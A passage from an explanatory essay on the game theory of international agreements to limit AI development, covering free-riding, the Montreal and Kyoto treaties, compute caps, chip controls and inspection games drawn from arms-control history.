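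Nearly every state joins when there is little to gain, but almost none do when there is a lot, a result Barrett calls depressing. If restraint is very valuable, two or three states will keep to it whether or not anyone else signs. Even with 200 states in the example, the treaty in the third row would still have three members.

The economist William Nordhaus calls this the "small coalition paradox" in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In his version, countries choose how much to cut their emissions, not just whether to cut them, and stable coalitions still have only two or three members. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level.

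A treaty can have full membership without having overcome free-riding. Negotiators can get everyone to sign by asking for very little, and Barrett counts that as free-riding too. Nearly every country belongs to the UN climate convention of 1992, which requires no emission cuts. A cap on AI training would attract signatures in the same way if it were set above anything anyone plans to build.

### Total effort, weakest link, best shot

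In the ten-state example, the benefit depends on total effort, because each state's restraint adds 2 regardless of who else takes part. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that some public goods depend instead on the weakest contribution or the best one. For example, a dyke around an island protects people only as well as its lowest stretch, while a vaccine has to be invented only once.

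The safety gained from AI restraint could depend on the participants' total effort or on the weakest participant, and people's views on this will depend on how they see the danger. If every hurried project adds to the risk, total effort matters and the ten-state example applies. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team thinks that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. In that case, restraint by nine states does little good if the tenth goes ahead.

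Suppose each state gets 20 if all ten restrain and nothing if any of them races. A state that races while the others restrain now has a net loss of 15, so it no longer benefits from free-riding, and the game is a stag hunt. A state that has to choose before it knows what the others will do should restrain only if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that all nine will. If the others decide independently, each must be about 86% likely to restrain. A government that doesn't believe in the danger doesn't expect to lose that 15, so if it stays out, it isn't free-riding in the usual sense.

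Model security, the protection of a model's weights from theft, is closer to the dyke. If five companies hold similarly dangerous models, a thief will try the one with the weakest security. Better security at the other four makes the world little safer, and the fifth may free-ride by remaining the weakest rather than pay to prevent harm that would fall mostly on strangers. Helping that company, or setting a minimum standard, does more good than further spending by the best-protected one. The comparison isn't exact, because thieves would prefer the most capable model and companies have commercial reasons to guard their weights anyway.

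Published safety research is more like the vaccine. Once somebody publishes a reliable way to detect deception in a model, every developer can use it, so a developer can free-ride by waiting for another laboratory to do the work. This may be the mildest of the three problems, because a rich state that values the result at more than its cost will pay for it alone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might sometimes provide AI safety this way. They also note that some safety work improves a model's capabilities, which gives governments a reason to keep it secret. That work then becomes a club good, which members can share while excluding everyone else.

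### Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators. It bans members from trading these chemicals, or products that contain them, with non-members. A country that stayed outside could therefore lose suppliers and customers.

A ban of this kind can lead a state to join once enough others have. In the ten-state example, suppose that each outsider loses 0.5 from each member's trade ban and the members lose nothing. An outsider still loses a net 3 by joining. When there are three members, it loses only 1.5 in trade by staying out, so it stays out. When there are seven, it would lose 3.5, so the last three states all join. Once all ten are in, a state that left would get 13.5 instead of 15. The treaty of three and the treaty of ten are now both stable, and negotiators have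 to reach the larger one. They could, for example, agree that the treaty takes effect only when seven states have ratified it.

The threat also has to be believable. Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat of trade restrictions was believable because the members wanted the restrictions for their own sake. Without them, production of the chemicals would have moved to countries outside the treaty, a problem known as leakage. As of 2008, the members had never had to impose the restrictions, according to Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*.

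Montreal also paid poor countries to take part. They got easier limits at first, and from 1990 rich countries covered their compliance costs through a Multilateral Fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Barrett thinks the payments helped make the trade threat fair, since some of those countries had little interest in protecting the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined, although illegal emissions of the chemical CFC-11 later showed that members could still cheat.

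Payments alone would probably not have been enough. In the original ten-state example, the three members could each pay 1.2 to bring in a fourth state. The fourth state would get 6.6 instead of 6, and the three payers would get 1.8 each instead of 1. But any payer could then stop paying and leave, and it would get 6 instead of 1.8 because the remaining three states would still find restraint worthwhile. A trade penalty helps because it also keeps the paying members from leaving.

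The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had neither a trade penalty for outsiders nor a comparable fund. Its targets called for industrialised countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average for 2008 to 2012, and it set no limits for developing countries. The United States never ratified it. Barrett recounts that Canada and Japan then demanded generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb before they would ratify. Granting this credit kept them in the treaty but reduced the cuts they had to make. Russia joined with an allowance well above what it was emitting.

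Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised emissions 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2005 they were about 30% above that target. It gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later. Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was a deeper cut in the following period, which a country could avoid by refusing the next set of terms. "There were no penalties for dropping out," Nordhaus said in a 2014 lecture reported in IIASA's *A new model for climate treaties* (2014). He also said that countries dropped out one by one, but only Canada formally withdrew. Others, such as Japan and Russia, stayed in and declined new targets.

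The difference in design is only part of the explanation. Ozone loss threatened every country with more skin cancer, substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the chemicals were well placed to sell the substitutes. Like those chemicals, advanced AI has few producers. But it is more like climate change in what countries would have to give up, because there is no cheap substitute for the most capable model.

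### What a tariff could do

Nordhaus proposed a climate club with the penalty that the Kyoto Protocol lacked. Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He modelled 15 regions, each following its own economic interest, with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%.

With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. For example, at a price of $25 a ton, with all the other high-income countries already members, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying outside the club and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, it gains $35.5 billion by joining and loses $8.6 billion by staying out.

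Across the whole model, a 3% tariff was enough to secure all the gains from cooperation when the target carbon price was $25 a ton, and a 5% tariff secured nearly all of them at $50. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not get every region to join. With medium tariffs, the average carbon price paid around the world was lower under the $100 target than under the $50 one. Many regions preferred to pay the tariff, so the club stayed small and could do little harm to those outside it. The designers of an AI agreement could make the same mistake by combining a very strict limit with a mild penalty.

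Canada, which left the Kyoto Protocol, joined most often in the model. It took part in 88% of the cases with a tariff, compared with 70% for the United States, 63% for China and 53% for India. Regions that trade a lot and can cut emissions cheaply are the most likely to join.

The argument is weakest in assuming that outsiders do not retaliate. In the American example, $36.7 billion of the gain from membership comes from trade, because the United States profits by taxing imports from countries outside. If those countries taxed American goods in return, much of that gain could disappear. China answered American tariffs with its own in 2018 and 2025. Barrett had warned that using blunt trade restrictions to enforce an unfair climate treaty might start a trade war.

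### Few leaders, many possible hosts

Agreement should be easier on AI than on climate in one respect, because the United States and China do most frontier development. Like the members of the treaty of three, each would know that the agreement would collapse without it, and the two could negotiate without waiting for 190 governments.

Countries that pause may not keep their lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years. Both estimates are rough and describe the field in 2025.

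Third countries could shorten that time even without a leading AI company of their own. They could rent data centres to companies from member states, a loophole that the American rules on overseas computing try to close. They could also attract companies and researchers who want to escape the limits. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, so a few departures could matter.

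Countries could also start from models that anyone can download, which would let them skip much of the original training. Their own training also takes less computation as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years.

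Countries that stay out can also make membership less attractive to others. Their companies, free of the limits, could undercut companies that obey them, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team expects the undercut companies to lobby their governments against joining. Members would also have to pay for monitoring the outsiders. Each member would pay the most at the start, when there are many countries to monitor and few to share the cost, so a small state has a reason to wait.

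### A coalition that controls the chips

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a halt to superintelligence development could work even if some countries didn't sign, because they would lack the chips to break it. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the processors in a few plants. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print their smallest features, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory these processors need. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could refuse to supply anyone else. Chips that other countries already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

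Members would get access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, and poorer ones would get technical help. Outsiders would face import bans on their AI services as well as the loss of chips. Members would have to stop their own citizens from helping with banned research abroad. A member that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters, so it would lose far more by leaving than Canada did by leaving Kyoto.

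Outsiders to Nordhaus's climate club can pay the tariff and keep polluting, but under MIRI's plan, the coalition would physically prevent outsiders from building a superintelligence if sanctions failed, by sabotage or by destroying hardware. Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, write that a halt "must extend to all countries". MIRI's plan is compatible with this only because the coalition would impose the halt on countries that had never agreed to it.

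That raises the question of who gave the coalition the right to do so. The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council, which could later admit others. Barrett recalls that when Britain took climate change to the UN Security Council, many countries without a seat were angry that so few would decide for everyone. Barrett also thinks that sanctions are acceptable only against free-riders, and a government that honestly considers the danger small would deny being one. A council of two would not be very inclusive, and Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, said at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026 that trust comes from inclusion and objective evidence, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

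The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments have dealt with countries that pursue dangerous technology against worldwide norms. North Korea is an awkward example because it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, endured severe sanctions and kept its bombs. The world has survived a nuclear-armed North Korea, but in MIRI's view a single failure with superintelligence could kill everyone.

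Chinese chip production is a more practical problem. The MIRI Technical Governance Team says that China is trying to reproduce every step of the supply chain and is making slow progress. If China stayed outside the coalition, it could use its own chips, even inferior ones, and sell them to other outsiders. If it joined and later left, it would still have its chip industry. American export controls give China a reason to build that industry faster, so the coalition may have less control over chip supply by the time it forms.

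The benefits would also be unequal. Blomquist and colleagues warn that restrictions on AI exports could divide the world into haves and have-nots, and that safety rules could hold back poorer countries' development. A halt would leave existing models and most of the world's chips where they are now. Countries that are behind would give up the chance to catch up, and in return would get supervised access to someone else's computers. The Montreal Protocol's poorer members got a better bargain, because its fund helped them switch to chemicals that did the same job.

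## Setting a limit that can be measured

A cap on AI development needs a number, and some numbers are much easier to cheat on than others. A good limit has to track the danger, so that a country that stays under it is less of a threat. It also has to measure something other countries can observe. Finally, it should be hard to approach unnoticed, because a country that gets close to the limit undetected can exceed it within a week.

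A limit on what models can do would track the danger most closely. Scher and colleagues would have preferred one, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and after training the dangerous model already exists. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests also miss dangers nobody thought to test for. Both groups base their limits on compute instead, because a developer can calculate it before a run starts.

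### What compute measures well and badly

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores from 38 standard tests to place 179 models on a single capability scale. The original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. In three families of Meta's Llama models, where they could isolate the effect of compute, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 on average. At that rate, a training run that used ten times the permitted compute would gain a little more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A run 20% over the limit would gain about 0.03, which is less than the gap between OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini.

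But better methods added about 0.3 a year without any extra compute. Compute is therefore a fair guide to capability among models of the same age, but a poor one among models made several years apart.

Nobody can see the operations from outside, so other countries have to look for chips. Even then, Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that one state cannot reliably tell from a distance what another state's chips are computing.

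The cost of a breach depends on where the limit is set. The table uses the H100, an Nvidia chip that cost about $31,000 in 2025, and the fairly optimistic running speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

| Size of training run (FLOP) | H100s needed to finish in 30 days | Approximate price of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 390 | $12 million |
| 10²⁵ | 3,900 | $120 million |
| 10²⁶ | 39,000 | $1.2 billion |

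Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 advanced AI chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. A training cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore be easier to police than one of 10²⁴, but it would allow much more capable models. The lower cap would be safer if everyone complied, but cheating would be easier to hide, which is tolerable only while a run slightly over the cap is still harmless.

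### A ban at 10²⁴ and a trigger at 10²⁵

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, chooses the low cap and adds three other limits.

| Activity | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model made before the agreement | 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run | 10²² FLOP | Needs advance reporting, approved methods and the consent of American and Chinese inspectors |
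| Chips in one place or working together | 16 H100s or the equivalent | Must be in a declared and monitored facility |

A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens would just fit under the main cap, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times the permitted computation. Scher and colleagues set the cap low on purpose, because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins and they expect methods to improve. The agreement's technical body could exempt some larger runs, such as those for medicine or self-driving cars.

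The limit on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many of them. A treaty cannot recall released weights, but it can forbid anyone to improve those models substantially.

The chip limit is meant to make secret breaches slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 and would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. But they would reach 10²³, the threshold for the ban on further training, in 73 days, so the chip limit protects that ban much less. Scher and colleagues say the limit may have to be lowered, perhaps to eight chips, which could still breach the ban in about five months.

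The EU's AI Act has a threshold ten times higher than MIRI's, and crossing it is legal. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can try to show that its model is less capable than the law presumes. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable.

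A trigger of this kind can be crude, since a mistake leads to some paperwork and testing and either side can correct it. Under a ban, a mistake could make a company lose its model or lead one government to accuse another of cheating. The two rules also differ on modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model normally takes on a provider's obligations only after using more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times what MIRI would allow.

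### Where the effort goes instead

A cap on training compute gives developers a reason to look for ways to make progress that don't count towards it. If the cap applies to each run or building, for example, a developer gains by splitting a project across several. MIRI's draft treats chips in different places as one cluster when they work together, and it forbids moving small stockpiles to avoid monitoring. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that companies will be able to train models across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so their verification plans have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

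Developers can also shift effort from pre-training, the initial training on a huge body of data, to post-training, which refines the model, or to running the finished model for longer on each problem. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, rely on both. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and that every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and their study was a reasoning model.

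MIRI's draft caps post-training but not the compute used to run existing models. Scher and colleagues accepted this gap because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. They warn that policing what running models do would be much more intrusive, and might become impossible as models improve. Their judgement has to be revisited with each new generation of models.

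A small training run can also gain capabilities from a large one through distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. The student's compute count leaves out most of the compute used to train the teacher, so a company behind the frontier can free-ride on the leader's spending. A cap would not remove this incentive, because companies could still distill large models trained before the agreement. A treaty could count the teacher's compute too, but inspectors would then have to establish where the student's training data came from. Under MIRI's proposal, inspectors would at least see the data for declared runs above 10²² FLOP.

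Undeclared chips would make all of this easier, and smugglers already move them in large numbers. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and the newer H200s. At $31,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in two or three days.

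These figures describe the failure of export controls that China never accepted. If China signed a treaty, it would promise to help find the chips, and MIRI's draft would track every new chip from the factory. But each country's first inventory, due within 120 days, would depend on records that leave out smuggled chips. China could submit an incomplete list in good faith, and the United States would have trouble telling it from a dishonest one.

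### How a fixed cap wears away

Even if everyone obeys, a fixed compute cap allows more capable models every year as training methods improve. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run at the cap can do what would have taken gᵗ times as much compute at the start. With a threefold yearly gain, a 10²⁴ FLOP run two years into the treaty matches a 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP run from when it began. With a sixfold gain, it matches a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

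| Yearly efficiency gain | Worth of a 10²⁴ run after two years | Cap needed by then to hold capability constant | Time for 16 H100s to match a 10²⁴ run of today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 6-fold | 36 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 20 days |
| 20-fold | 400 times | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 2 days |

The threefold figure used by Scher and colleagues comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and covers only pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists similar figures: the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that compute needs halve every eight months (about 2.8-fold a year), Amodei guesses fourfold, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate threefold. The last estimate is less comparable, because Gundlach's group started from the price of running models, not the compute needed to train them. In *The Price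 of Progress* (2025), they found that the price of a given test performance fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition.

The sixfold figure is the central estimate of Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They first estimated that capability rises by 0.168 when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). This let them separate the effect of better methods from that of extra compute, and they found that better methods alone raise capability by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore a factor of e raised to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 6.

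The 0.168 is the weak point because it comes from only three families of models. Separately, those families imply savings of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate was ninefold. They also had to assume that small and large runs benefit equally. If large runs benefit more, a cap as low as 10²⁴ would lose its effect more slowly than these averages suggest.

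MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher numbers. For each of a dozen capability levels, its author tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach it. The requirement fell 16-fold a year at the median level and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The author forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

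A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the method could not be reliable because its estimates for single levels ranged from about twofold a year to about 30,000-fold. The critic also argued that two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute skewed the results, but withdrew the point when the author removed them and still got 16-fold and 44-fold. Newer models may do well partly because developers train them with the tests in mind, which would inflate the result. Even so, the critic agreed that threefold was too low for what the author was measuring.

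That was catch-up, the speed at which an existing capability becomes cheaper to reproduce. It is the right measure for a treaty meant to keep others from getting today's most powerful models. It is less useful for predicting how soon someone could surpass those models under a cap, because some catch-up comes from distillation, and the cap would prohibit training new, larger models to distill from.

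Treaty drafters should still plan for a rate faster than threefold. Governments can raise a cap that turns out to be too low, but they cannot easily get back a dangerous model trained under one that was too high.

### Lowering the cap or restricting research

One response is to lower the cap as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts do this regularly, using a broad set of capability tests. If the compute needed to reach a given score fell by three quarters, the panel could cut the cap by the same proportion. The AI Act already requires the European Commission to amend its threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

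An international body would find it harder to change a threshold. Under MIRI's draft, the body's director-general could change one immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Either country could therefore keep the change from lasting if it benefited from the old threshold.

Enforcing a lower cap also means looking for smaller clusters. If the chip limit had to fall threefold a year to keep pace, a limit of sixteen H100s would drop below two after two years and below one after three. At a sixfold rate, it would be below half a chip within two years. Ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

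They conclude that the treaty must also slow improvements in methods. Their draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, help people train them outside monitored facilities, or produce more efficient AI chips. They also worry about sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold on its own. A cap adjusted once a year could not keep up with many such jumps.

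Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". Under their draft, governments would punish researchers for banned work, track where former AI researchers work, and place American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. The draft also forbids teaching or publishing the banned work. In the United States, this ban would raise a constitutional question left open since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information secret even if private citizens had produced it. The world would also lose any benefits of cheaper models and more efficient chips.

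A research ban is also hard to monitor. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, few enough for governments to know many of them. They expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project. But a new approach to AI might need only a few people with ordinary computers, and counting chips would not reveal them. If methods improve anywhere near as fast as the higher estimates, the cap depends on the research ban, which is much harder to check than the cap itself.

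### Warships and warheads

A country that gains from a limit may still break it on purpose, interpret an unclear rule in its own favour, or obey the rule while exploiting what it leaves out. Countries did all three under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the displacement of warships.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number. Navies legally built cruisers right up to that limit, which started a new competition. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to cap their total cruiser tonnage as well.

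The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga each displaced about 36,000 tons, though the limit for ships of their kind was 33,000. The United States relied on a clause allowing an extra 3,000 tons for protection against air and submarine attack, but it was debatable whether the clause applied to these ships.

Italy cheated by declaring its Zara-class cruisers at 10,000 tons when they were well over 11,000. One of them, the Gorizia, had to dock at British-held Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, and the British could see that it was overweight.

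An AI treaty would face the same variety. A secret training run at 10²⁵ FLOP would be cheating, to be met with detection and punishment. Spending heavily on running old models would be lawful under MIRI's draft, so the only remedy would be to amend the treaty. Definitions can settle some disputes over cases between these two. For example, chips can perform more operations per second at lower precision, so the draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

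Measurement can cause a dispute even when the rule is clear. In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. American formulas relied on tests in Nevada, where the rock deep below the site weakens the waves. Waves from the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan arrived stronger, so the formulas made Soviet explosions look bigger than they were.

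The error could be large. If seismic magnitude rises by about 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, an uncorrected difference of 0.3 makes a 150-kiloton test look like one of about 375 kilotons. From 1984 the Reagan administration accused Moscow of "likely" violations, but Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the measurements were consistent with Soviet compliance. The two governments had agreed to overlook one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, but this helped little because they could not agree on how big the explosions were.

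Estimates of training compute have a similar weakness. An inspector who knows that 390 H100s ran for 30 days will calculate 10²⁴ FLOP by assuming they ran at half their maximum speed, or 6 × 10²³ by assuming 30%. That gap would be a difference in capability of less than 0.1 on Ho and colleagues' scale, but it could determine whether one government accused the other of breaking the treaty.

To deal with their dispute, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site in 1988. The treaty finally came into force in 1990, with new provisions for on-site measurement.

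## How much inspection it takes to deter cheating

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every secret training run, as long as they catch enough that a government thinking of breaking the cap expects to end up worse off. The number they need to catch depends on what the government stands to gain and lose by cheating.

### The odds that make cheating a bad bet

Suppose that in the earlier example of two powers and a cap, A now watches B, and a breach is a single gamble. B gets 3 if it keeps to the cap. If it cheats and A misses it, B gets 5. If A catches it, the agreement collapses, both race, and B gets 1. With detection probability p, the expected payoff from cheating is 5(1 − p) + p, or 5 − 4p, which is no better than keeping to the cap once p reaches 50%.

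Suppose A can also impose a penalty worth 3, so that B ends up with −2 if A catches it. Cheating is now worth 5 − 7p, and the chance of detection has to reach only 2/7, or about 29%.

More generally, let G be what B gains from a breach that A misses and L what it loses from one that A catches, both compared with keeping to the cap. Cheating does not pay when

p ≥ G/(G + L).

In the example, G is 2, and L is 2 without the penalty and 5 with it. If a lone lead in AI is worth 30 instead of 5, G rises to 27. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating is then 93%, or 84% with the penalty. A government that thinks the winner takes everything will therefore risk cheating under inspections that would deter a government that expects less from a lead.

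Whether B cheats depends on how likely B thinks it is to be caught. A government that overrates its skill at hiding things may cheat even if the true probability is well above 50%, so inspectors who keep all their best methods secret may catch more cheating but deter less of it. The formula also assumes that A finds the breach in time to do something about it.

### Why both sides keep each other guessing

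Inspections cost money and use up goodwill, so A would rather skip the ones that will find nothing. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when Melvin Dresher worked out how to spread a few inspections over many periods and Michael Maschler asked what happens if the inspector announces a plan. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2016) extends the work of both.

Suppose an inspection costs A 0.2 and always finds a breach if there is one. A's payoff comes first.

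| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A inspects** | 2.8, 3 | 0.8, 1 |
| **A does not inspect** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |

If A always inspected, B would comply, so A would stop inspecting to save money. B would then cheat, and A would start inspecting again. The only equilibrium is for both to randomise. A inspects half the time, which makes B indifferent between complying and cheating. B cheats 20% of the time, which makes A indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, because either gives A an expected payoff of 2.4.

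With the penalty of 3, A needs to inspect only 2/7 of the time, but B still cheats 20% of the time. B's cheating rate has to keep A indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so it depends only on A's payoffs, which the penalty doesn't change. Halving the cost of inspection to 0.1, by contrast, would halve B's cheating to 10%.

B cheats in this game because A has no reason to inspect a country it expects to comply. Maschler's solution was for the inspector to commit to a rate in advance, for instance by drawing lots in a way both sides can check. If A commits to inspecting slightly more than half the time, B does best by always complying. A then gets about 2.9 instead of 2.4, and B gets 3 as before. The penalty is now useful, because with it A can keep B compliant by committing to a rate just above 2/7.

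A treaty could specify the inspection rate and the lottery, as von Stengel suggests. No government would then have to justify a particular visit, and a visit would not amount to an accusation.

A yearly quota of inspections is weaker than a rate, because the other side can count the visits and cheat safely after the last one. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over a quota in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, according to an essay on AI verification in War on the Rocks, an American security publication.

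Von Stengel's formulas give some idea of how much four more visits could help. Suppose that twelve suspicious tremors occur each year, that Moscow wants to hide one test behind one of them, and that getting caught would hurt it as much as succeeding would help it. Under the best announced schedule, American inspectors have a 55% chance of running out of visits before the last tremor if they get three, and a 10% chance if they get seven. If getting caught would hurt Moscow five times as much as succeeding would help it, the chance with three visits would be 17%, because the inspectors could save more of their visits for later tremors.

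Neither government chose its number this way. The War on the Rocks essay describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The governments also disagreed about other things. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

### Several weak checks and their false alarms

Suppose A has four independent ways of finding a secret training run, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that all four miss it is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so A has a 59% chance of catching it. That is enough to deter B in the original gamble, though no single method would be.

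The calculation is correct only if the checks fail independently. If B hides its chips inside a working factory, it may defeat both the satellite search and the search of electricity records, and the other two checks together have only a 36% chance of detecting the chips.

B can also choose how to cheat. It might train at a hidden site, rent chips abroad, falsify the records of a declared data centre or buy a stolen model. If A would catch three of these 80% of the time and the fourth 20% of the time, the average detection rate is 65%, but B will choose the fourth and face only a 20% chance of being caught. A therefore gains nothing by improving its checks on the other three, and should assign its next inspector to the fourth.

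Any test will also sometimes raise a false alarm about an honest country. Suppose B has a 5% chance of cheating, and the test detects 60% of cheating countries but also flags 5% of honest ones. In 1,000 such cases, the 50 cheating countries would set off 30 alarms and the 950 honest ones about 48. Only about 39% of alarms would be correct, so a government that retaliated after every alarm would usually be punishing an honest country. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance that B is cheating rises to 88%. It therefore makes sense to treat the first alarm as a reason to investigate further.

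Adding checks makes false alarms more common. If each of the four 20% checks has a 5% false alarm rate and A acts on any alarm, B has a 19% chance of being punished even if it complies. Compliance is then worth less than 3 to B, and the chance of detection needed to deter B from cheating rises from 50% to 59.3%. The four checks together provide 59.0%, which is comfortably above the original threshold but just below the new one.

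### What else an inspector learns

Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would almost certainly detect cheating, but states hardly ever agree to such access. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse mainly because of what else the inspectors would see.

In their model, A monitors B, which may secretly arm. In each period B can pay k for an attempt that succeeds with probability s. If the attempt fails, A still detects it with probability t. B's success or A's detection ends the deal. V is how much better off B is after succeeding than after punishment, and d is again the weight on the next period. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and A can offer up to that much as a reward for compliance. When A relies only on its own intelligence, a deal can hold if

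d[s + t(1 − s)]S ≥ dsV − k.

The left side is the reward that B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. A has to watch more closely if B can build the weapon faster. With d = 0.95, S = 4, V = 10 and k = 0.5, A needs to detect only about 2% of failed attempts if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 21% if the chance is 20%, and 45% if it is 30%.

The amount of inspection needed also depends on how much advantage cheating would bring. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb changes the balance more when nobody is supposed to have any.

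When A's spies and satellites cannot provide enough monitoring to deter cheating, B has to give A access. But that access may reveal B's weaknesses and so make an attack or an arms build-up more attractive to A. If A needs more access than B can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even though both would be better off with one.

Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict between transparency and security, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. If B started to cheat under perfect monitoring, A would see it immediately and be no worse off than if there had been no deal, and both would have saved the cost of an arms race in the meantime. Distrust alone therefore cannot explain why arms control is rare, because B could remove it by allowing full inspection. The basic model leaves out false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman note would make a deal harder to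 keep.

### Saddam's palaces and Britain's empty cupboard

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It nevertheless obstructed United Nations inspectors for years. Almost every obstruction involved Saddam Hussein's palaces or his Special Security Office. Inspectors needed to question the office's staff and search its buildings because it had the job of hiding the weapons programmes, but it was also responsible for protecting Saddam's life.

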